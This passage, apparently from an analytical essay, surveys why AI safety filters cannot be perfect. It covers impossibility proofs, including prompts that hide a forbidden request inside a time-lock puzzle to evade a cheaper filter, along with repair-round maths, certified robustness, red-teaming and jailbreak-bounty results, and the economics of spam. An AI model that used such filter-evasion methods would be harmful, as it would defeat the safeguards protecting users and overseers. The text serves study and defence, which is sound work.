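In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves a theorem that fits the guardrail's job more closely. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper must decide from the code whether each may run. A program must never perform one forbidden operation, which he calls opening the safe. The gatekeeper clears a program only on evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

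For any gatekeeper that never clears a harmful program, there is a harmless program that it can never clear. This program searches for evidence, of the kind the gatekeeper accepts, that the program itself is harmless. If it finds such evidence, it opens the safe, and otherwise it keeps searching. If such evidence existed, the program would find it and open the safe, so the gatekeeper would have cleared a harmful program, which contradicts the assumption. The evidence therefore doesn't exist, which means that the gatekeeper can't clear the program and that the search never ends, so the safe stays shut.

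A gatekeeper that refuses every program it cannot clear will never admit a dangerous one, but it will hold back some harmless ones, which makes it less useful. This loss may be small. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the trouble comes from programs built to cause it, not from typical ones. He also points out that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that contains all the programs it must admit and none that it must refuse, rather than a verdict on every program. Such a list exists for some sets of obligations.

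If every program must stop after T steps, the gatekeeper can check each one by running it in isolation for T steps. Any inspection of the code that is much faster than this must sometimes give a wrong answer or none, because a program could run the inspection on itself within the T steps and then do the opposite of what it predicted.

### Instructions that a cheaper filter cannot see

A filter usually has far less computing power than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker could exploit this difference. The attack uses a *time-lock puzzle*, a cryptographic puzzle that anyone can seal quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computing. The attacker seals a forbidden request in the puzzle and encodes the puzzle in the wording of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model does enough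 computing to open the puzzle and follow the request. A filter that does much less cannot open it, or even distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, as cryptographers generally believe. It also needs a model that solves puzzles and follows the instructions inside, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may be contrived. The proof therefore rules out a general method for building filters that use little computation and work on every model, but it does not show that any model now in use is impossible to filter. Ball and colleagues defend contrived examples by citing a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that people regarded as a theoretical curiosity until a thief used it in 2016 to take more than $60 million.

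Checking the model's answers runs into the same difficulty. For any model, they construct a second one of similar speed whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. They choose the standard of harm to suit the proof, so this result also shows only that such models can exist. They conclude that filters outside a model cannot guarantee safety, and that the model's own judgment has to be part of the defence. A filter as powerful as the model might be able to read a sealed prompt, but they ask why one would not then use the filter in place of the model.

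### What repeated repair can achieve

Vassilev and Pérez-Acle hold the defence fixed while looking for its weakness, but real designers repair their systems. Majumdar and Chavan reply to Vassilev by proving what repairs can accomplish. They assume N possible attacks and a series of testing rounds. In each round, every attack that still works has a probability of at least p of being discovered, whatever happened earlier. They also assume that each discovery leads to a working repair that later updates do not undo.

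A given attack then stays open for t rounds with probability at most (1 − p)^t. Adding this up over all N attacks gives

chance that any attack is still open ≤ N(1 − p)^t ≤ N exp(−pt)

To bring the chance down to d, the designer needs at most

t = ln(N/d) / p

rounds. With 10,000 attacks, a 1 percent chance of discovery and d = 0.05, this is ln(200,000)/0.01, or 1,221 rounds. At one round a day, the designer could be 95 percent sure of having covered everything after about three years and four months.

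In this formula, doubling the number of attacks to 20,000 adds only 69 rounds, while halving p, the chance of discovery, doubles the number of rounds. But p usually depends on the number of attacks. If a tester can try only one attack per round, picked at random from the 10,000, then p is 0.0001 and the formula gives 122,061 rounds. If a tester never tries some kind of attack, p is zero for that kind and the guarantee no longer holds.

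Testing can slow down over time, but if it slows too quickly, the designer may never find an attack. Suppose the chance of finding an attack in round t is 1/t from the second round onwards. The designer is then certain to find it eventually, because those chances add up without limit. If the chance is 1/t² instead, the attack has a 50 percent chance of never being found.

The assumption that repairs last is also hard to satisfy. Majumdar and Chavan note that further training can weaken a model's earlier safety training, and that one successful retest proves little when a model's answers vary at random. They suggest keeping a growing collection of known attacks that every new version must block, along with harmless requests that it must let through, so that a designer can't pass the test by blocking everything. This collection tests only known cases, so showing that a model is protected against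 variations needs a further argument.

### When the set of attacks keeps growing

The guarantee weakens if new attacks keep becoming possible. A model that accepts longer prompts is open to attacks that would not have fitted before, such as prompts that steer it with a long series of examples. Connecting a model to new tools also makes new attacks possible. Majumdar and Chavan prove that, under similar assumptions about discovery and repair, the designer still eventually covers each attack, though there may never be a moment when all of them are covered.

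A designer could face an endless list of attacks and block one per round, in order. Attack 500 would be blocked in round 500 and stay blocked, and every other attack on the list would eventually be blocked too. But after any finite number of rounds, the next attack on the list would still work.

The backlog can also be large. Suppose 100 new attacks become possible in every round, and each open attack has a 1 percent chance of discovery per round. An attack then lasts 100 rounds on average, so the system settles at about 10,000 open attacks. The backlog stops growing at that point, but there are always undiscovered attacks for a patient attacker to look for.

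On these assumptions, the contest is endless partly because designers keep raising the limit on the length of an interaction. For any fixed limit, there are finitely many attacks, so the repairs finish in finite time, although that time could be impossibly long. Raising the limit starts the work again. This supports the claim of an endless race much more strongly for products that keep gaining abilities than for a narrow filter whose inputs never change in kind.

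Repairing whole families of attacks shortens the work dramatically. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks and each round tests one of them at random. When k attacks are open, the chance of hitting one is k/1,000, so the next discovery takes 1,000/k rounds on average. If each repair fixes only the attack that the tester found, the expected total is

1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 7,485 rounds

The last attack alone takes 1,000 of them. Now suppose the attacks fall into 10 families of 100, and finding any member lets the designer close the whole family. The expected total becomes

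10 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) ≈ 29 rounds

If a repair blocks the whole family of attacks only half the time, the figure doubles to about 59, still far below 7,485. Research that finds the common cause of many attacks could therefore help far more than faster testing. This gain depends on the attacks in each family sharing a cause that one repair can fix, and blocking one wording of a request may not block its paraphrases. It also depends on testers encountering every family reasonably often.

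### Certificates for small changes

In some settings a designer can rule out infinitely many attacks without finding any of them. The most widely applicable method for image classifiers is *randomised smoothing*. The designer makes thousands of copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common answer. A small change to the original picture barely alters the mixture of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority.

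The guarantee takes the form of a radius:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(s)

Here σ is the strength of the noise and s is the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label. Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations, which is 0 for a share of 50 percent, about 1 for 84 percent and about 2 for 98 percent. With σ = 0.5 and a share of 98 percent, R is about 1.03. No change smaller than R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

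The size of a change to a picture is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all its colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 such values, so an attacker who spread a change of size 1 evenly across them would shift each by less than one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. Turning a black 10-by-10-pixel square white is a change of size 17.

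Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a system labels correctly and for which the designer can guarantee that no change to the picture within a given radius will alter the label. The table shows recent results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

| Work | Guarantee | Accuracy without attack | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | Very probable | 79% | 0.5 | 74% |
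| Hedayatnia and colleagues | Very probable | 79% | 1.0 | 64% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | Very probable | 68% | 3.0 | 29% |
| Hu and colleagues | Certain | 57.0% | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| Hu and colleagues | Certain | 41.0% | 1.0 | 22.4% |

The higher figures come from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025). Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues clean each noisy copy with an image-generating model before classifying it, and train the classifier on the copies that the cleaning distorts most. A similar method from 2022 reached 59 percent at a radius of 1.0. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet pictures, so each of their percentages has a margin of error of about nine points.

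Smoothing gives a guarantee that holds only with very high probability, because the designer has to estimate s from a sample. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid sampling by building a network whose output can never change by more than its input does. If the winning label leads by a wide enough margin, no small change to the input can overturn it. They scaled this design to 2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and raised the best certified accuracy for such networks at radius 1 by 8 points. That accuracy is still far below the smoothing figure. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also says that smoothing achieves better certified accuracy than exact methods and works on larger models and datasets.

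Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) write in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that the sampling usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the model for each input. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures this way takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per picture. Lin and colleagues cut the computation almost tenfold and report higher certified accuracy, but they sample from an approximation of how the noise affects the model, so the reliability of their certificates depends on how accurate that approximation is.

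For language models, Majumdar and Chavan cite erase-and-check, a method which guarantees that certain additions of limited length will not get a harmful prompt past a filter, provided the filter recognises the prompt without them. The guarantee does not cover harmful requests that an attacker rewrites from scratch.

### Whether verification could end the race

In 2018 Ian Goodfellow, Patrick McDaniel and Nicolas Papernot hoped that verification could end the race between attackers and designers. A test can show only that particular attacks fail, whereas verification would prove that no attack of a stated kind can succeed. Such proofs for image classifiers, called certificates, partly support this hope. A new attack cannot overturn a valid certificate, but attackers have often studied and broken defences that were supported only by tests.

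A designer who wants a proof has to state exactly what it should establish. "The label stays the same for every change smaller than 1" is exact, but an attacker with a sticker need not stay within that limit. "The answer is harmless" still needs an exact definition. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, try to give AI security the kind of definitions that helped cryptography. They describe a game in which an attacker with stated powers tries to make a system violate a condition, and they prove results about combining separately secured parts. The condition has to come from outside the theory. In systems with many purposes, they write, "neither correctness nor usefulness can be algorithmically defined", and what counts as harmless depends on who is judging.

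Verification is therefore most promising where a designer can replace a judgment about meaning with a rule about actions. For example, a program can block any payment to an account that the assistant's owner has not approved, whatever prompt led to it. If the check has no flaws, this could end the contest over that action. Attackers could still turn to anything the rule does not cover, much as British card fraudsters moved to foreign cash machines when shops began asking for PINs.

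### Why an imperfect defence may be good enough

The impossibility theorems don't measure how much effort an attack would take or how much damage it would do. One system may have a flaw that a teenager could find in an afternoon, and another a flaw that would take more computing power than any criminal has. Only the first flaw is likely to lead to much damage. Vassilev notes that his proof doesn't show attackers how to find the prompts it concerns. In NIST's announcement, he recommends constant testing, continuous updates and preparation for quick recovery, until "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources", which would deter attackers even though flaws remained.

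A proof that repairs will eventually finish also doesn't establish how much harm will occur before then. During the 1,221 rounds in the earlier example, attackers can use any flaw that remains, and when the designer learns of a flaw from a real incident, somebody has already been hurt. A spam filter's owner can tolerate this, but where a single successful attack would be disastrous, even one remaining flaw is a strong reason to limit what the system can do instead of relying on a filter to recognise every dangerous request.

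## Tests of defences by researchers, contestants and bounty hunters

*Red-teaming* is the practice of attacking a defended system to measure how much effort an attack takes, which proofs don't measure. Some red-teamers are researchers checking a published claim. Others compete for prizes, or work for a government institute or the company that built the system.

A test needs a defended system, a list of goals for the attacker and a way to decide whether each attack succeeded. Prompt injection is fairly easy to score, because a program can check whether an email assistant forwarded the private document. Jailbreaks are harder to score, because somebody has to judge whether an answer contains enough forbidden detail. Testers often leave that judgment to another language model, which an attack can also fool. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) therefore checked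 their successful attacks by hand.

### Replayed attacks and adapted attacks

Static tests, which replay a collection of old attacks, need few resources and are easy to repeat. But the collection contains only attacks that beat earlier models, and the designer may have used the same attacks to build the defence. A low attack success rate may mean only that the defence can detect those attacks.

In an adaptive test, the tester studies the defence first, then repeatedly tries an attack and uses the system's response to choose the next one. A person can do this, and so can a program that keeps the most promising attempts and varies them. Cryptographers have long assumed that the attacker knows the design, because a defence that relies on secrecy fails once somebody learns how it works.

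Researchers have repeatedly broken defences for image classifiers. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten methods for detecting manipulated pictures and got past all ten. With Anish Athalye, they examined nine more defences in 2018 and broke seven, one of them only partly. Florian Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen in 2020 and broke them all. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues put the number broken in the 2018 study at eight, and say that later analysis has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. Breaking a single defence became so routine that researchers stopped considering it worth publishing.

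Defences held up better when designers trained the model on attacks and kept re-optimising those attacks against it as it learned. According to Nasr and colleagues, only this kind of training has given image classifiers meaningful robustness, and only against the kind of attack used in training. Researchers usually test it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, and let the attacker shift each colour value by up to about 3 percent of its range, which people can barely see. In 2024, after a decade of work, the best classifier, from Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, labelled about 74 percent of the pictures correctly under a standard set of automated attacks. Ordinary classifiers at the time labelled nearly all unaltered pictures correctly.

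### Twelve defences for language models, then eight more

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, found that designers of language-model defences had mostly gone back to static tests or generic automated attacks with small budgets. They selected the attack they thought most likely to beat each of twelve published defences. Attack success rates near zero had originally been reported for most of these defences.

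| Approach | Defence | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% success |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Success in every case tried |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI | Above 90% |
| | PromptGuard | Above 90% |
| | Model Armor | Above 90% |
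| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A check the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 95% |

Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model does not overlook it. When Nasr and colleagues replayed a benchmark's stock attacks against these defences, as few as 1 percent succeeded. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2 percent with stock attacks to 96 percent with other attacks.

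The defence MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same action both times. An automated search that tried many variations succeeded 76 percent of the time without any information about this design, and 95 percent of the time with full information. Keeping the design secret would therefore have helped somewhat, but most attacks would still have worked.

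In 2025, Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants, who produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent, while the contestants together succeeded in all of them.

These results can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested each one on roughly the tasks its own designers had used. They also used plenty of computing power and guided their search with the detectors' confidence scores, which a real attacker may not have. They tested whether each defence could be broken and deliberately did not consider how much effort it took. They grant that a detector can still stop unsophisticated attackers, who include many spammers and fraudsters.

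Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar result earlier that year in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They used 100 tasks to test eight defences on two agents, which are language models that can take actions such as sending email or making payments. Both agents were built from small open models. Adapted attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence. One defence, a detector, had caught 61 percent of the original attacks but caught only 1 percent of the adapted attacks on one agent and 10 percent on the other. Zhan and colleagues had complete access to the agents' internal settings, which an attacker can get for an open model but not normally for a commercial one.

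### Retraining on the attacks that testers find

Designers can retrain a model on the attacks that testers discover. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether discovering more attacks produces a better defence. It used two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which learn by trial and error to write prompt injections that work. Against a small open model on 560 practice tasks, PISmith succeeded on 69 percent of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 percent and collected 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods not used in training.

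The copy trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. The most successful of the three methods hijacked it on 19 of 40 test tasks (47.5 percent), compared with 11 (27.5 percent) for the other copy. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, gives these counts and notes that the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model. The percentages therefore overstate the risk on an ordinary task.

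He and colleagues ran four such comparisons, with two models and two methods of retraining, and the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three. Apart from the comparison above, though, the differences were tiny. The larger collection did worse by one task in one set-up, worse by two in another, and better by one in the last. With only 40 tasks, gaps that small could easily be chance. The study gives good reason to doubt that a bigger collection reliably helps, but much weaker reason to think that it does harm.

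Their explanation is that once an attack program finds a trick that works, it keeps earning its reward by rewording that trick for one task after another. To test this, He and colleagues had a language model identify the techniques behind each collection of attacks and rate, from 0 to 1, how well they accounted for a separate set of attacks. RL-Hammer's rating levelled off at about 0.20 on the first model, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first couple of rounds. When they gave an attack program extra reward for finding techniques it had not used before, the rating rose to about 0.60. Defences trained on these more varied attacks failed on 0 to 10 percent of the same 40 tasks, even when attackers could make about 250 attempts at each. This is what one would expect if designers repair attacks by family, because thousands of rewordings of one trick let them close only one family.

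Retraining can also make an agent less useful. One of the models completed 40 percent of ordinary tasks before retraining and only 15 or 16 percent after the simpler of the two standard methods. An agent that stops work whenever it meets suspicious text is hard to hijack but not very useful. He and colleagues retrained an agent with their own method, and it completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original, 65 percent compared with 62 percent.

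Other designers have adopted the defence that worked best for images. During training, the method in *SecPO* (2026) uses 240 trials to search for the best injection against the model's current state. The paper's evaluation also analyses the attacks that still succeed.

### What a break costs in human effort

Contests and timed tests can measure how hard people had to work to make an attack succeed, which a success rate alone leaves out. The company Gray Swan ran a three-week prompt injection contest against 13 leading models, with a $40,000 prize pool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user.

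All 13 models failed some of the time. Contestants needed about 12 attempts per success against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest, and about 200 against Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest. Successes rose in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, so contestants showed no sign of running out of attacks. The prize pool came to less than $5 per successful attack, too little to be the main reason for so much work. Contestants presumably also worked for reputation and enjoyment, which don't motivate criminals in the same way.

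Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest, which began in December 2024, was similar in scale. It offered $10,000 in prizes for hijacking an email assistant protected by various defences, and 839 participants sent in about 208,000 distinct attacks.

Gray Swan has repeated its contest several times. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week public bounty with large prizes, aimed at agents as companies deploy them. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, attacks carried over from the contest succeeded less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. This is real progress, but the attacks were replayed from other models, so the figure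 has the same weakness as any static test.

The longest record of jailbreak testing comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, filters that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited outsiders to look for a *universal* jailbreak, one method that works on most forbidden questions in a subject. In the first bounty, participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours without finding one, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The estimate is rough, ranging from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and relies partly on hours that participants reported themselves.

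In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare four later tests. They count a break as serious if one method gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Filter system | Attempts | Serious breaks | Attempts per break | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate checks on questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 100% |
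| Question and answer judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 150% |
| Cheap filter first, better one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 28% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% |

The price of a break roughly quadrupled, while the filters became far cheaper to run. The production version refused only 0.05 percent of real traffic. Participants spent about 1,736 hours attacking it. The only one who succeeded needed 30 hours, and that method still failed on at least one of the eight questions.

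A single break is weak evidence, though. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four breaks on average, and the chance of seeing one or none would be about one in nine. The difference between the production version and the two systems before it could easily be due to chance. Anthropic also changed the questions and the structure of the bounty between tests. The bounty's participants failed to find a universal jailbreak for the third system that answered every question in full detail, but experts working outside the bounty later found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

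Disguising a jailbreak prompt to get past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Spammers have the same problem when they garble an advertisement so much that it stops selling. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises on a set of hard science questions. The model answered 74 percent correctly without a disguise, 49 percent with one and 32 percent with the other. Because the two results differed so much, they expect attackers to find other disguises that reduce accuracy less.

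Experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse in one system, and more than seven hours in another released six months later, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The first jailbreak relied on a publicly known weakness, but the second required a new method. The experts had still found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested, and the improvement was very uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's red team said that the latest models from some companies took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. Defences against requests outside biology were often much easier to break, and more capable models were not noticeably safer. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort each company had put into its defences.

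In AISI's 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on all the malicious hacking requests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked. The figure in the earlier test was seven hours, but that test covered a different subject, so the difference doesn't show that jailbreaks have become easier to develop.

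Human attackers now need considerably more time to break models where companies have invested in defence, chiefly against a few kinds of dangerous request. In those areas, the expert work needed has risen from minutes to hours or tens of hours. It has risen much less elsewhere, and open models still take little effort to break because users can switch off the filters and train away the refusals.

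### When AI does the attacking

All of these prices are based on people doing most of the work. Carlini and colleagues measured how far a language model could replace them. They gave AI agents the paper and code for a published image defence, and asked for altered pictures that would beat it. Their benchmark has 51 defences in the original code written by their designers or other researchers, and 24 that experts had rewritten as clear exercises for students. The agent that did best on the exercises broke 75 percent of them but only 13 percent of the real defences. Another agent, built on a stronger model, broke 21 percent of the real ones.

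Untidy research code was much of the obstacle for the models, and it hindered people too. Of 211 papers with published code, Carlini and colleagues could get the defences from only 46 to run after a few hours' work on each. Those scores date from early 2025 and come from models that are several generations old, so they are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

Tests of prompt injection provide better evidence about current models. Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built an attacker out of 16 AI agents in eight teams. The agents try injections, share notes and look up each other's best results. Together they get 320 attempts at each task. The table gives the share of 100 tasks on which each model withstood every attempt. The first column of results is for a weaker attacker, run by Gemini 3.6 Flash, and the other two are for the strongest, run by Gemini 4 Argon.

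| Model under attack | Weaker attacker, 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 (open model) | 9% | 5% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon was both the best defender and the best attacker. Its defence looked perfect against the older attacker, and a designer who had stopped testing there would have concluded that prompt injection was solved. When the newest model attacked, it succeeded on one task in three. In this experiment, the designer's lead lasted only until attackers had a model of the same generation.

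The attackers also improved with practice. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts on 34 percent of tasks when the strongest attacker used a fixed library of techniques, but on only 5 percent when the attacker began with an empty library and added each new success to it. A method found on one target made the next easier to break, so the hundredth break can take far less effort than the first.

Two features of the test make the models look weaker than they would be in use. First, the attackers' goals were harmless actions, such as logging an invented blood pressure reading, which a model has less reason to refuse than a theft. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to test whether models ignore stray instructions, separately from whether they recognise a crime. Second, they switched off the Gemini models' external defences. In a separate trial against Gemini 3.6 Flash with those defences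 on, a version of their attacker succeeded on 6 of 80 tasks, with only 25 attempts per task. The only published program they could find for comparison succeeded on 2.

Jailbreaking is also becoming more automated. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI staff using a program that sent thousands of prompts to a model until it gave a recipe it had first refused. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of expert time may therefore soon be the wrong measure of how hard a system is to break.

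### Counting the attacker's computing

If programs do the attacking, a natural unit is the computing they use. Most tests count attempts instead, and treat them all as equal. But one attempt might consist of pasting a request into a ready-made template, while another might require the attacker to run a model more than a hundred times. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose counting the arithmetic operations behind each attack. For a model with N parameters that processes L *tokens* (words or pieces of words), the number of operations is about

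2 × N × L

Ehghaghi and colleagues add up the operations performed by every model that takes part in an attack, including any that rewrites the prompts. An 8-billion-parameter model, for example, uses about 4 trillion operations to write a 250-token answer. The researchers then plot the share of forbidden requests that have succeeded against the average computing used per request. Their main measure is the amount used by the time half the requests have succeeded.

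They applied this to Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. They tried three kinds of attack, with up to ten attempts at each request. The table shows how many trillions of operations it took to reach 50 percent success.

| Training stage | Ready-made templates | Rewriting by a second model | Search using the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
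| Before instruction training | 9 | 11 | 59 |
| Trained on example answers | 52 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Then trained on preferences between answers | 41 | 80 | 521 |
| Then trained by trial and error | 26 | 72 | 504 |

The middle stage was the hardest to break. With templates, the final version, which a company would normally release, cost half as much to break as the middle one. A tester who used only the expensive search would have judged the last two versions about equal. An attacker who cares about cost will use the templates, so the cheapest method that works determines the cost of an attack.

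Results from larger models called for similar caution. Within one family of models, going from half a billion to 7 billion parameters multiplied the resources needed for the more demanding search by 20, but those needed for templates by only 2.8. Safety training could even make some attacks harder and others easier. One model trained for safety took somewhat more resources to break with templates or rewriting than the version without that training, but the search that used the model's internals reached 50 percent success, which it had not done before.

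All these costs are small in absolute terms. The expensive search took Ehghaghi and colleagues between 3 and 10 hours for 200 requests on one graphics processor, or one to three minutes per request. If renting the processor cost $1 an hour, each request would cost at most five cents, and a twentyfold increase would bring that to a dollar. For small open models with no filters, a higher computing bill is unlikely to deter an attacker who expects to earn money. The method would be more informative about large commercial systems, but outsiders usually don't know how many parameters those have.

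Counting operations also leaves out human labour, which was the main expense in the Anthropic and AISI tests. A full account of an attack would include both, along with the price of access to the model.

### Testers and criminals

Testers differ from criminals in ways that can make attacks look either easier or harder than they really are. Gray Swan's contestants could see the agent's conversation with its user and knew which action they had to cause. A real attacker would have to find these things out first. Dziemian and colleagues also warn that their figures don't show how often attacks happen in practice. Contestants run no legal risk, and someone with permission to attack can fail 200 times and carry on, whereas companies that deploy models may detect and ban an abusive user.

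But contestants follow the contest's rules and stop when it ends. In Gray Swan's contest, each attack had to work in a single exchange, so nobody could build up a deception over several. A criminal can keep a successful method private for months, or avoid the model altogether and bribe an employee. Tests of a model's defences don't include attacks that bypass the model, even where those are the cheapest.

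Success also means something different to the two groups. AISI scores whether a model complied with a forbidden request, and it cautions that compliance doesn't show whether the answer was accurate or whether a novice could have used it. It also expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop a comparable jailbreak, but a novice may be able to buy one instead. If a jailbreak took 30 hours of expert work at $100 an hour, the $3,000 cost would put off most people who want a single forbidden answer, but a seller could recover it by charging 300 customers $10 each.

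## Markets that pay for beating filters

Spam is one of the longest-documented cases of attackers earning money by getting past a learning system. Email providers have filtered it since the 1990s, and researchers have measured what spammers earned, what sending messages cost them, and how they responded when someone interfered with their income.

### The moves and who paid for them

Spammers could get past the earliest keyword filters with almost no effort by misspelling words, while designers had to keep extending their lists by hand. In 1998, researchers proposed filters that learn from sorted mail, and free versions spread from 2002. Spammers lost some sales when they padded messages with innocent words to beat these filters, but designers had to keep retraining them. Image spam, from 2005 to 2007, was probably harder on designers, since extracting text from a picture takes far more computing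 than counting words.

Sender reputation shifted more of the cost to spammers. A provider that uses it refuses mail from computers that have recently sent spam. Shared blacklists of such computers date from 1997. Once providers checked these lists in real time, spammers could no longer rely on a few servers of their own, so they built *botnets*, networks of other people's infected computers under one operator's control. In 2008 one blacklist contained 4 to 6 million addresses at any given time. Part of the burden fell on the owners of the infected computers, who had no part in the contest.

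In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) judge that anti-spam efforts changed how spammers worked but did not much change the spam problem. Spammers answered content filters with programs that made every message slightly different, and they sent more mail to make up for what the filters stopped. By 2008 they were sending an estimated total of more than 120 billion messages a day.

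### What a million messages earned

Kanich and colleagues measured sales from spam by infiltrating a botnet called Storm. They ran eight of the machines that relayed instructions from Storm's operators to the infected computers. They replaced the links in some of the instructions so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised online pharmacy. The copy recorded each attempt to pay and then showed an error message. The table covers 26 days in March and April 2008.

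| Stage | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | |
| Accepted by the recipient's mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 1 in 4 |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 1 in 12.4 million |

The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88, or just under $100 each. Revenue per million messages was therefore

$2,731.88 / 347.59 = $7.86

Kanich and colleagues assume that the pharmacy and the spammer split this about equally, which leaves the spammer $3.93. Commercial spam services reportedly charged a little under $80 per million messages, so anyone who paid that price would have lost about $76 on every million.

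Storm kept sending pharmacy spam anyway. Kanich and colleagues suspect that its operators were running the pharmacy campaign themselves, in which case their main expense would have been paying two or three good programmers. They point out that only the operators had reason to send the messages Storm used to infect new computers, and that the pharmacy messages went to the same mix of addresses. The researchers handled about 1.5 percent of the botnet. Scaled up to the whole botnet and a full year, the pharmacy campaign would have brought in about $3.5 million, half of it for the spammers.

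Storm also used spam to recruit computers that would send more of it. In two other campaigns, Storm's messages offered a fake electronic postcard that would infect the computer of anyone who opened it. About one message in 265,000 succeeded in the first campaign and one in 178,000 in the second. At those rates Storm could add between 3,500 and 8,500 computers a day.

With margins this thin, a small improvement in filtering can have a large effect on profit. Suppose sending a million messages costs $3, leaving the spammer a profit of 93 cents, and sales are proportional to the number of messages that reach an inbox. If better filters stop a tenth of the spam that used to get through, revenue falls by 39 cents and profit by 42 percent. A spammer who sends for 50 cents per million loses only 11 percent of his profit. Suppose instead that every filter goes from stopping 99.9 percent of spam to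 stopping 99.95 percent. This small change halves the number of messages that get through. The first spammer then has a net loss of $1.04 per million, while the second still makes $1.46.

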